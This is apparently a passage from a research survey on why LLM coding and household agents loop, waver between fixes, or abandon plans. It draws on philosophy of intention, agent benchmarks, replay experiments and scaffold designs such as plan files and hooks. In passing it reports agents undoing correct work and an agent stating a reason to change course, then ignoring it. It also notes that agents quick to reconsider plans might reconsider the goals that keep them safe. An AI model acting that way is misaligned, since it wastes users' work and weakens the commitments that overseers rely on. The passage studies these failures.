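False reports of what a move did can sometimes break loops too. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a simulated puzzle with four movable parts that can block one another. With accurate reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 23% of runs. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded in about 66%, and repeated sequences of moves became about a quarter less common.

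This result fits the copying view, because false reports make the history less repetitive. It would also fit an agent that reasons from each report and tries something new when the report changes. The measure of loops is also weak. Zenkri and Brock counted any sequence of three or more moves that appeared twice in a run of up to 20. With four parts there are only 64 possible three-move sequences, so even 20 random moves would usually contain a repeat. Successful runs also end sooner, so they have fewer chances to repeat a sequence.

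### Tests of temperature and model size in agents

If action loops have the same cause as token-level loops, the same changes should reduce both. Raising the temperature reduced looping in every model that Pipis and colleagues tested, but Chen and colleagues saw no reduction in their agent at a temperature of 0.7. A penalty on reused tokens didn't help either, though a tool call has to reuse some tokens, such as the tool's name. Both tests used compaction, which causes many loops by removing information, so they provide little evidence about loops that occur when the agent can still see the record.

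Comparing models by size is cleaner. When given the full history, Chen and colleagues' agents looped in 26–33% of runs with the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3, and most often with the 14B version. Statement loops on LoopBench fell by more than half across the same three models. The agent rates come from different tasks and few runs, but they don't suggest that larger models avoid action loops the way they avoid repetitive reasoning.

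### Actions in new words and switches between approaches

Agents often repeat an idea without repeating the text. An agent may retry a failed edit with different spacing, or search for the same function under another name. Persistent errors can explain this where copying exact text can't, because a model that keeps favouring the same wrong diagnosis may express it differently each time.

Some of these near-repeats are useful. In Chen and colleagues' runs with the full history, 46.7% of actions repeated an earlier tool call with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments that returned the same result. Such actions were more common in runs that solved the task. An agent that checks a grid cell by cell, for example, would produce many of them.

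Switching between approaches is harder to explain as learned repetition. An agent that copied its last action would stay with fix A, not move to fix B and back. Induction heads could continue an alternation, since "after A comes B" is a pattern they can copy, but the agent would first have to leave A and return to it for some other reason. Persistent errors could explain why the agent returns to A after B fails, if the model still ranks A as the most likely diagnosis, but not why it would leave A again when it has learned nothing new.

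The easy-cycle explanation accounts for movement back and forth, as in the network where the model kept returning to the start. A coding agent would similarly undo its changes and begin again whenever the next edit is hard to find. Because removing an edit is easy and fits many situations, the agent could also destroy correct work. But the explanation predicts a return to the same starting point, whereas an agent that alternates between two developed fixes has to rebuild one of them each time.

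## The view that loops come from replanning without commitment

The basic cycle of a language-model agent does not bind it to its earlier decisions, which are just more text for it to weigh. On one view, this is why agents waver. Even with stable preferences and a complete history, an agent eventually switches from one possible fix to another because it reconsiders the choice at every step. The remedy would be commitment, a disposition to keep to a decision unless specified grounds for reconsidering it arise.

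### Intentions as settled questions

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that forming an intention settles a question. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he explains that plans raise further questions about means, rule out options that don't fit, and guide action. A coding agent that intended to finish fix A would next ask which function to edit instead of comparing fix A with fix B again.

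Bratman takes his test case from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and he can't weigh one value against the other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision follows from something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman argues that by switching between decisions, the young man governs himself less over time than if he had kept to the first one.

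The case resembles Abraham's, but Bratman's complaint doesn't depend on any loss. A plan made today normally continues yesterday's plan and fills in its details, but the young man has broken that connection.

Some changes of plan are reasonable. Bratman says it would be stubborn to keep to a plan after learning something that gives conclusive reason to drop it. Plans also have levels, so a law student who moves from criminal law to tort law still has the plan of earning a law degree. An agent that alternates between A and B likewise keeps its overall plan to repair the date parser. Bratman would still count the alternation against it, because it could have kept to the lower-level plan as well.

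One of Bratman's arguments for his view assumes that intentions exist to settle questions. He concedes that the argument is inconclusive, because a critic could reply that an intention settles a question only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour it, which the young man never thinks. Bratman therefore adds a comparison with people who act together, each of whom intends to fit their part to the other's. Someone who follows through on a plan treats their earlier self in a similar way, but the two programmers who undo each other's work on different shifts don't treat each other this way.

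### Dropping an intention without a reason

Broome (2001) argues in *Are intentions reasons?* that an intention is not a reason to act. If it were, people could justify a bad action just by deciding on it. An agent's decision to rewrite a parser, for example, would itself be a reason for the rewrite.

*A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (Altner, 2021) describes Broome's restriction on how an intention may lapse. Someone who intends to do something must go on intending it or reconsider it, unless they come to believe that they have done it or that it is impossible. Someone whose intention simply vanishes breaks the rule. But Broome doesn't say when reconsidering is justified, so the rule allows a person to reconsider for no good reason and then drop the intention.

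Altner objects that Broome's rule makes endless shuffling rational. In his version of Sartre's story, Paula decides in the morning to join the resistance. In the evening she feels regret about her mother, reconsiders and decides to stay. The next morning she feels she is betraying her political ideals and reconsiders again. She keeps going back and forth until she can no longer do either. She never breaks the rule, because she reconsiders each time she changes her mind.

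Broome could reply that deliberating has drawbacks, so Paula should at some point conclude that she ought to stop. Altner answers that a firm decision to stop would also make her ignore important news, such as a sharp decline in her mother's health. She could decide to reconsider only for relevant news, but Broome's theory doesn't explain what makes news relevant.

Bratman and Broome would therefore disagree about a coding agent that compares A and B again, learns nothing new and switches from A to B. Bratman would say that the agent governs itself less well over time, while Broome would say that it broke no rule. If compaction instead deletes the agent's plan to finish A, and the agent starts on B without comparing the two, Broome would call this irrational forgetting, although the agent may have made the best choice its context allowed. Both verdicts assume that a language-model agent has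 intentions.

Altner's rule is that people should reopen a decision only if their new information would have changed their original assessment. In the date-parser run, this rule allows the return to fix A, because B's test results would have changed the agent's original assessment. It doesn't allow the second removal of A. The switching-cost test leads to the same conclusions, but to apply Altner's rule, the agent must also know why it made the earlier decision.

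### When an artificial agent should reopen its plan

In the late 1980s, Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack turned his theory into a design for artificial agents. The design belongs to the belief-desire-intention tradition, in which software represents an agent's beliefs, goals and current plans separately. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes how the design handles reconsideration. A filter discards any option that conflicts with the current plan, unless a second mechanism, the filter override, lets it through for deliberation. The override has to take less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate about everything.

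Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared such designs in a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. "Bold" agents reconsidered only after completing their current intention, "cautious" agents reconsidered at every tick, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did best when the environment changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

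A language-model agent that re-decides at every step resembles a cautious agent. A code repository seems to favour boldness, because it usually changes only when the agent edits it. But every test result can change what a debugging agent knows, and a new result can make a plan obsolete just as a change in the world can.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose each review of the plan costs c steps. At each step there is also a probability h that the plan becomes worthless, which the agent discovers only at its next review. If it reviews the plan every k steps, it wastes (k − 1)/2 steps on average before discovering each failure. Its loss per step is roughly

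c/k + h(k − 1)/2

which is lowest when k = √(2c/h). If a review costs one step and plans fail once in 50 steps, the agent should review its plan every ten steps. If plans fail every other step, it should do so every two steps.

Cariani considers fixed timetables too crude because the decision to reconsider a plan should depend on what has changed. In Tileworld, an early override rule by Pollack and Marc Ringuette reopened the plan when another hole was worth more than the current one by a set number of points. That rule takes little computation but works only in Tileworld. Comparing how desirable each option is overall would work anywhere, but it would take almost as much computation as deliberation. Cariani proposes reopening a plan whenever a conflicting option is much better on some single measure that the agent can check with almost no computation.

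For a coding agent, that measure could be the number of failing tests. Suppose the agent in the date-parser run reopens the choice only when the other fix has left at least two fewer tests failing. Three tests fail with B, and only one failed with A, so the agent reconsiders and returns to A. B's result is worse than A's, so the agent then keeps A and works on the remaining failure. The rule stops the agent from removing A a second time if both results are still on record.

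### Comparing the current plan with a fresh one

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) propose a general standard called the counterfactual priority change criterion. They treat a plan as a stack, with the main goal at the top and the current task at the bottom. For the date parser, the stack might be "make the tests pass", "change how the parser reads years" and "edit this function". The agent should step back if replanning from any level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next.

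An agent that steps back too early spends time rebuilding the plan it already had, while one that steps back too late spends time on a plan it would have dropped if it had looked. Lucassen and colleagues expect capable agents to approximate the criterion for when to step back, since rebuilding the whole stack at every step would be slow. They also warn that an agent that readily reconsiders its plans might reconsider the goals that keep it safe.

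The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They had each model solve quadratic equations that it couldn't factor, but told it to try factoring first. At intervals, they interrupted its work and asked whether it should change method. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change shortly before it made one. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The answers varied with the wording of the question, and the experiment covered only a single switch from a bad method to a good one.

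The criterion has a weakness when two options are close. In Lucassen and colleagues' pseudocode, the planner is a function that returns one plan for any set of facts, but a model that samples its output can return several. The earlier agent, for example, favours fix A over fix B by 55 to 45. If it replanned while working on A, it would choose B 45% of the time, and under the criterion it should then step back even though it had learned nothing.

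Altner raises the same problem for the philosopher Luca Ferrero's rule that people should reconsider if deliberating now would lead them to a different decision. When the reasons don't settle a choice, each new deliberation can lead to a different decision, so the rule lets Paula shuffle forever.

### Short and long plans when information is missing

How far ahead an agent should commit depends on how much it knows. In October 2026, Huang, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* with a game in which an agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. The agent knows which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect.

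Agents with short plans relied only on what they had observed, so they might plan no further than the next unexplored room. Agents with long plans guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route and replanned only when the game rejected a move. Some of these agents also received statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

The table gives the ranges across three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), each of which attempted 100 floor plans.

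| Type of plan | Tasks solved | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 0–0.1 | 4.2–4.5 |
| Long, without statistics | 99–100% | 2.6–3.1 | 3.6–4.1 |
| Long, with statistics | 100% | 1.5–1.6 | 2.5–2.6 |

With statistics, long plans needed about 40% fewer model calls than short ones. Without statistics, long plans needed only 3–19% fewer, and the agents failed about three times per task.

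These results are evidence against always committing to a full plan. A failed move does little harm in a game, but an agent that acts on a guess could do lasting damage to a live database. Huang and colleagues recommend long plans only when the agent has reliable information and can recover easily from mistakes. A mixed policy also worked fairly well. With statistics, agents that began with long plans and switched to short ones after several failures averaged about one failed attempt and 2.7–3.0 calls per task.

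The 40% saving probably overstates the benefit of commitment, because the agents with short plans never received the statistics. The statistics were also perfectly accurate, since Huang and colleagues calculated them from the same 100 floor plans.

The agents tended to treat these statistics as facts. In another version of the task, the model wrote a formal description of the map and a separate program worked out the route. When Gemini was given the statistics, its failed attempts that contradicted known connections rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per task. It sometimes put back a likely connection that it had already found to be absent. An agent that holds on to an assumption like this could keep returning to a route that has failed.

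In this study, commitment means planning further ahead, not resisting reconsideration, and Huang and colleagues didn't count reversals. Still, the results for agents with short plans are indirect evidence that frequent replanning needn't lead to wandering. When the coin was two moves away, these agents averaged 3.14 calls on a task that requires three actions (two moves and picking up the coin). The evidence is only indirect because a single call could include several moves.

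### Plans that agents write and then leave

An agent can write a plan and still not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had three models write a plan and then work step by step with the plan in their context. A program checked whether each run contained every step of the plan in order, allowing other actions in between.

Oota and colleagues report that 22–45% of runs kept to the plan on ALFWorld (household tasks), Mind2Web (web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (coding issues), although their detailed results include a lower figure of 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena, 42–68% of runs kept to the plan.

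Agents abandoned long plans more often than short ones. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of plans with six or seven. Only part of this drop is explained by longer plans giving an agent more chances to skip a step. Gemma-4-26B kept to 50% of the shorter plans. If it had skipped each step independently, it would have kept to about 36% of the longer ones, but it kept to only 5%.

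Leaving a plan can be sensible. For example, an agent that planned to search a drawer and then a shelf should skip the shelf if it finds the object in the drawer, but the program would count this as a failure to follow the plan. The program's judgements are also rough. On 100 household runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

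Oota and colleagues then built scaffolds that made the plan control the run. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the coding issues. It had solved 44% and 38% with no plan, so just having a plan in the context made little difference.

These gains come from more than commitment. The scaffold that reached 92% carries out several candidate plans and picks the best result. To check whether the extra attempts explained its gain, Oota and colleagues gave the ordinary agent three attempts and picked the best in the same way. The scaffold still did better by 12–38 percentage points on the household tasks, depending on the model. The scaffold that reached 44% breaks the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers.

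Two of their other scaffolds allow a more direct comparison. One follows its original plan to the end, while the other can revise the remaining plan after each step. The table shows the share of tasks each solved.

| Model | Household, fixed plan | Household, revisable plan | Coding, fixed plan | Coding, revisable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 56% | 63% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55% | 66% | 30% | 24% |
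| Gemma-4-26B | 52% | 55% | 25% | 17% |

Replanning helped all three models on the household tasks, where an agent has to discover where things are. On the coding issues, it helped DeepSeek-V4 slightly, but the other two models did better with a fixed plan. Across all four benchmarks, the revisable plan did better in 7 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations.

The coding results for Qwen and Gemma are what we would expect if replanning made weaker models waver. But Oota and colleagues didn't measure how often agents returned to an abandoned approach, and the two scaffolds differ in their prompts as well as in whether they replan.

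### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

Some agents stick with an approach too long. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies runs in which an agent writes that something conflicts with its plan or its other beliefs, then acts as though it had resolved the conflict.

In one run, an agent had to recover missing database records from a log file. At steps 15, 25, 31 and 37 it noted that the file wasn't there. At step 37 it also wrote that it could work with the five records it had, but at step 38 it continued its original search by running another integrity check on the same database.

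This is close to the evidence needed to call the agent incoherent, because it stated a reason to change course and then ignored it. Stronger commitment to its approach would not have helped, since the agent needed to drop that approach sooner.

Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs of OpenHands with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line problems. Of the 16 runs that Claude flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). In 43 runs with Gemma 4 31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning, so Claude had nothing to flag in them.

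Nobody checked by hand whether the flagged passages fit the definition. Counting words such as "but", "wait" and "however" separated failed Qwen runs from successful ones about as well as the flags did. Of the runs with many such words, 90% failed, compared with 39% of the rest. Hard tasks might produce both more expressions of doubt and more failures. In the failed Qwen runs that Claude flagged, the first flag typically came 84% of the way through, when the run may already have been going wrong.

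### Why replanning alone cannot cause a reversal

An agent that uses a fixed method of planning should arrive at the same plan each time it replans from the same facts with the same values. Replanning at every step may waste time, but it gives the agent no reason to switch plans.

The facts change as the agent works, but progress on fix A only strengthens the case for continuing with it. Replanning without commitment therefore can't explain a reversal without new test results unless noise or lost information also plays a part. Either is more likely to change the decision when the options are nearly tied.

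Noise can come from random sampling or from errors in the agent's estimates. In the earlier example with two equally good fixes, such errors caused about three mistaken switches in ten decisions. If the agent reconsidered only twice in the same period, it would make about 0.6 mistaken switches on average. Frequent replanning therefore causes more mistaken switches when the estimates are noisy, but not when they are stable.

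This also gives a noisy agent a reason to commit to a plan even if thinking takes no time. Each mistaken switch wastes 4 steps, so each review of the plan wastes a little over one step on average. If we use that average as c in the earlier formula, and plans fail once in 50 steps, the agent should review its plan about every 11 steps.

Mistaken switches are most likely when the options are nearly tied. The same errors would make the agent leave fix A at about 29% of decisions when the fixes are level, but at only about 2% when A is 10 steps closer to completion than B. Commitment also does the least harm in near-ties, because the agent gives up little by staying with its current option.

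An agent that has lost the result favouring A may switch to B even if it plans soundly. Commitment can prevent the switch only if the decision to choose A stays in the context after the reasons for it are lost. The agent would then have to trust a decision it could no longer check.

A lack of commitment is thus better understood as a condition that lets other causes produce reversals. An agent that never reopened the choice between A and B could not alternate between them, however noisy its estimates were. But it could still repeat a useless search, as the agent in the database run did, because repeating a search doesn't involve reopening a decision. It would also have kept fix B even after all three tests failed.

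## Experiments that separate the explanations

All four explanations can fit the same transcript, so reading more transcripts won't show which is right. A better test is to go back to the moment before a reversal, change one thing, and let the agent choose again.

In the date-parser run, that moment comes just before the agent removes fix A for the second time. By then, it has seen one test fail with fix A and three fail with fix B.

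### Replaying a run with one element changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behaviour should show the effect by experiment. They propose saving the environment partway through a run, editing only the history the agent sees, and letting the same agent continue. The edit might repair an error, insert one, substitute neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment they cite, the rate at which a model corrected a wrong claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when the identical claim was moved between the model's own reasoning and a message from a user, tool or memory.

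A snapshot of a run can leave out something that affects how the run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

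Min and colleagues compared agents before and after compaction, rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded actions. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Min and colleagues didn't measure whether the rebuilt states matched. Random mismatches would add noise to the comparison without favouring either side.

A replay experiment also needs a baseline in which nothing changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gets one by redrawing the same decision from the same context. Measuring whether the run succeeds after an early step is redrawn requires redrawing every later step too, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. So far, Shah has tested the method only on invented cases with known answers. Researchers studying reversals can avoid the problem by recording only the agent's next action.

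Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, illustrate why the baseline matters. They took 237 conversations in which a model did worse when given a task bit by bit than when given it all at once. In each replay, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and resent the user's later messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But they tried about six replacements per conversation and compared each with the original result rather than an unedited replay. If an unedited replay beat the original result 15% of the time, six unedited replays would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which reduces such chance improvements but doesn't eliminate them.

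### Ruling out the task and the environment

Some agents switch because of a problem outside the agent, and researchers should check for this before they test any of the four views.

An agent may reverse its decisions because its instructions conflict. Suppose a user asks for a fix that handles every date format and also changes as little code as possible. The agent could abandon one approach to satisfy the first request, then return to it to satisfy the second. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs by six models and found that one measure of consistency averaged 0.72 on structured tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones. Differences between the models on this measure were not statistically significant. These figures describe variation between runs, but ambiguity could also make an agent reinterpret its task within a run. If the switching stops when a researcher drops one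 of the two requests, the conflict between them probably caused it.

Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, can also mislead the agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. Agents often write their own tests, and these may be flakier. An automatic scan in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found a rate of possible flakiness of 0.435 for agent-written tests and 0.301 for human-written ones, though a flagged test need not be flaky. If a test wrongly fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it eight times, the agent has a 57% chance of seeing at least one false failure. It is reasonable for the agent to abandon a correct fix after such a failure and return to it when the test passes. Rerunning the tests many times on the saved code for each fix would show whether they are flaky.

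Hidden tests can be wrong as well. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken, some because their tests reject correct work. An agent that can't see these tests won't reverse its decisions because of them, but a researcher who relies on them may misjudge which fix was correct.

The environment may also have changed between steps. Network access, computing resources, software dependencies and changes the agent left behind can all affect test results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents repair several bugs in one project. Agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but 36.5% when the agents inherited their own earlier changes. If parts of fix B remain after the agent restores fix A, A may really work less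 well than before.

### What each view predicts

Once these causes are ruled out, five changes to the date-parser run would help separate the explanations. The table gives each explanation's prediction of how often the agent removes fix A again.

| Change | Unstable preferences | Lost memory | Learned repetition | Replanning without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore B's test results and the reason for leaving B | Little change | Removals nearly stop | No change, or more removals if the record adds a pattern to continue | Fewer removals if the record widens A's lead |
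| Reorder or reword the options | The choice changes | No change | Fewer removals if the new wording breaks the pattern | No consistent change |
| Sample the decision many times | One choice per wording, or a mix if the agent has several orderings | Mostly the choice that suits the visible information | Mostly the action that continues the pattern | A mix, near even if the fixes look equally good |
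| Lower the temperature | The choice still depends on wording | Little change | More removals | Fewer removals |
| Require new evidence before reopening the choice | Removals stop, but the stated preference still varies | Removals continue if old results look new | Removals continue unless the scaffold blocks them | Removals nearly stop |

No published study appears to have made all five changes to the same reversal, but several have tried parts of the design.

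Restoring the record best separates lost memory from learned repetition. The record-removal experiment by Chen and colleagues favours lost memory, at least for single repeated calls, but *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* reports results that favour learned repetition. Qwen3-8B's average score across eight simulated environments rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9 when the scaffold regularly deleted all but the latest exchange. An agent whose only problem was forgetting should have done worse after the deletions. However, these scores measure performance rather than reversals, and GPT-4o-mini did better on household tasks with its full history (62.0 against 54.5).

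Adding a record makes the context longer, so researchers should compare its effect with that of irrelevant text of the same length. When Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with neutral text, scores rose by 0.069 with short replacements and by 0.068 with replacements as long as the originals. The old replies had evidently lowered scores through their content rather than their length.

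To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in removals from 50% to 30% by resampling, a researcher would need about 93 samples of each version. If nobody saved the state, the researcher can instead use the method in *GraphACM* (2026), which matches equivalent states across separate runs and compares the actions taken from each. This method can't hold memory constant, because two runs can reach the same state with different histories.

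Changing the temperature is a less reliable test than it seems. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks in every configuration. Even at temperature 0, the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B solved in one scaffold varied from 19.8% to 25.2% between runs. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, so an agent given a new temperature from the start may never reach the decision under study. Experimenters should instead change the temperature at the saved state.

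The effect of temperature also differed by model. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in one scaffold, while Devstral 2 did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. DeepSWE-preview's gain is what we would expect if the repetition were learned, but Bjarnason and colleagues didn't count loops.

Requiring new evidence to reopen a choice works only if the agent can tell which evidence is new. An agent that has lost B's results could rerun B's tests, treat the same three failures as new evidence, and reopen the choice.

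A useful sixth test would be to change the goal, because an action chosen to meet a goal should depend on it, while a habit might not. Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, at 208 points in household tasks where an action had just failed. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the failed action and to a better one, under the real goal and ten substitutes. LLaDA preferred the failed action whatever the goal, but a Qwen model did not. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in blanks across a passage, whereas most agents use models that write from left to right. The result is therefore a clear example of a habit that ignores the goal, but it gives little idea of how common that habit is.

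### Which results would count as incoherence

If the agent stops removing fix A once B's results are back in its context, its preferences were probably stable and it was choosing sensibly given poor information. In that case, the wasted steps are incoherent only if the agent could have kept a record of those results itself.

If the agent has the full record and its choice still follows the order of the options, the loss comes from incoherence, because the agent uses 4 steps per switch on a difference irrelevant to its goal. A mix of choices under resampling is also incoherent if the record clearly favours A, because the agent leaves itself worse off by its own estimate each time it removes A. But the mix doesn't show that the agent has conflicting preferences, since noisy estimates would produce the same result.

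Learned repetition is harder to classify, because an action the model would take under any goal doesn't reflect the agent's own standards. If a rule requiring new evidence stops the reversals, that doesn't show what caused them.

Forgetting can also expose an unstable preference that the record would hide. Researchers would need to vary the record and the order of the options together to detect this. The table shows invented results for how often the agent removes A.

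| | A listed first | B listed first |
|---|---|---|
| With B's results | 5% | 5% |
| Without B's results | 10% | 80% |

Averaged over both orders, restoring the record cuts removals from 45% to 5%, so someone who varied only the record would conclude that forgetting explains everything. But order shouldn't matter to a forgetful agent with stable preferences, and here it determined the agent's choice when the record was missing. Removing A is still incoherent, because the agent can see that A is already in place and that switching takes 4 steps. A better record would prevent these removals without making the preference any more stable.

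### Comparing models and scaffolds

Unstable preferences and learned habits should stay with a model when its scaffold changes, while lost memory and a lack of commitment should depend more on the scaffold. Two large studies that compare models and scaffolds seem to disagree about which matters more.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 coding tasks. Agents with the same model but different scaffolds got the same result, success or failure, on 71–93% of tasks, compared with 47–88% for agents with the same scaffold but different models. The gap in success rate between scaffolds shrank with newer models, from 19.4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

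Part of the difference in agreement comes from the models' success rates. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1%, so they could not have agreed on more than 48.5% of tasks. Success rates alone do not explain the agreement between scaffolds. The two Claude Opus 4.5 agents agreed on 93% of tasks, compared with the roughly 67% expected by chance from their success rates.

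In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of model and scaffold. They tested whether the model or the scaffold matters more to how well features of a run predict success. One feature was the rate at which runs return to earlier patterns of activity. The scaffold explained 50.8% of the variation between combinations in how well this rate predicted success, and the model family explained 20.3%. But with 43 scaffolds to fit, randomly shuffled scaffold labels explained about 33% on average. Subtracting that leaves about 18 points for the scaffold, much closer to the figure for the model family. Chance can inflate the model-family figure less because there are only six families.

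The studies also measure different things. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked mainly at which tasks an agent solves, while Ma and colleagues looked at what a pattern of behaviour implies about success. In a separate comparison of actions and errors, they found that the scaffold usually mattered more than the model, except in long, exploratory runs, where the model mattered more in 12 of 18 comparisons. Those runs most resemble the long tasks on which agents loop.

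Returning to earlier patterns was associated with failure in almost every combination. Successful runs did it less in 113 combinations and more in only 3. They also did less of what Ma and colleagues call backtracking in 102 combinations and more in 8. Their backtracking measure labels each step by its type, its stage in the run and whether it follows an error, so a healthy cycle of editing and testing can count as backtracking. By contrast, a lower error rate was associated with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48.

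Task difficulty could explain much of this too, as Mehtiyev and Assunção found for run length. Every agent's failed runs were 14–112% longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were 10% longer on average, possibly because stronger agents check their work more.

Neither study can show what causes a reversal. Changing the scaffold changes the tools, instructions and memory together, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task. A better comparison would run several models in one scaffold and vary only what the scaffold keeps in the context.

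### Incoherence as variance between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in a different sense. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that an agent's attempts at a task share, and variance is the error that differs between them. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues record which tests the agent's code passes. If an agent passes a given test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore p, so an agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that always fails scores 0.

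Error-incoherence is almost unrelated to sequential incoherence. Suppose an agent alternates between fixes A and B in every run until it runs out of steps. It always fails, so its error-incoherence is 0, although every run is sequentially incoherent. Another agent picks A or B at random at the start and then sticks with it. If only A passes the test, this agent's error-incoherence is 0.5, although it never reverses a decision.

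Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of its actions. On SWE-bench, they split each task's attempts at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although the two groups had similar scores. Reversals could contribute to this, since an agent that keeps switching between two fixes may run out of steps before finishing either. Any other source of noise that builds up over a run could also contribute. Counting reversals in the longer and shorter attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

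## Plans, task lists and checkpoints that hold an agent to earlier decisions

Reminding an agent of its plan has had mixed results in controlled tests. Software that tracks what the agent has already read, changed and run has done better, raising success rates and lowering cost. There is much less evidence on reversals, because only one of these experiments, a small one, tested whether agents return to ideas they have already rejected.

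### How each device works within a step

The table shows how five devices would act when the agent in the date-parser run is about to remove fix A for the second time.

| Device | What it does at this step | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan file, reread at every step | Puts "finish fix A" in the context | Lost memory of the decision |
| Task list | Shows "try fix B" as completed | Lost memory of what the agent has done |
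| Log of rejected approaches | Adds "fix B: three tests failed, against one for A" | Lost memory of the results |
| Saved versions | Keep a copy of the code with fix A in place | None, but they limit the damage from any cause |
| Rule for reopening a decision | Blocks the switch unless a new result favours B | Replanning without commitment |

The log is the most useful of the three written records here because it contains the reason for the decision. The line "finish fix A" doesn't include that reason, so an agent that now favors B can't use it to check the decision and may just rewrite the plan.

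The reopening rule would also stop switches caused by unstable preferences. A learned habit of repetition is harder to correct with written records. If an agent keeps rerunning its tests because the right edit is hard to find, a plan that names the function to edit might help it move on.

Saved versions also lead the agent to switch by mistake more often, because switching takes fewer steps. In the earlier example with noisy estimates, if a saved copy reduces a switch from 4 steps to 1, the agent makes four or five mistaken switches in ten decisions instead of three. It still wastes fewer steps overall, 4 or 5 instead of 11 or 12.

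### Reminding and binding

A list that the model can rewrite or ignore serves as memory but doesn't bind the agent to its earlier decisions. Binding it requires a constraint that holds even when the model would now choose differently, such as a scaffold that prevents the agent from reopening a finished item.

Anthropic draws this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code. Users write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model treats as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, they need a hook, which is a check that the scaffold runs before a tool call. In the date-parser run, a hook could reject any edit that removes fix A unless the agent has logged a new test result since choosing that fix.

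Claude Code enforces some rules of its own. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 can't edit a file until they have read it in the current conversation. According to Anthropic, newer models can skip the read in some circumstances.

A scaffold can also make keeping a decision the default without enforcing it. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the planner can output "continue" at each call to keep its current subgoal without rewriting it, or it can write a new one.

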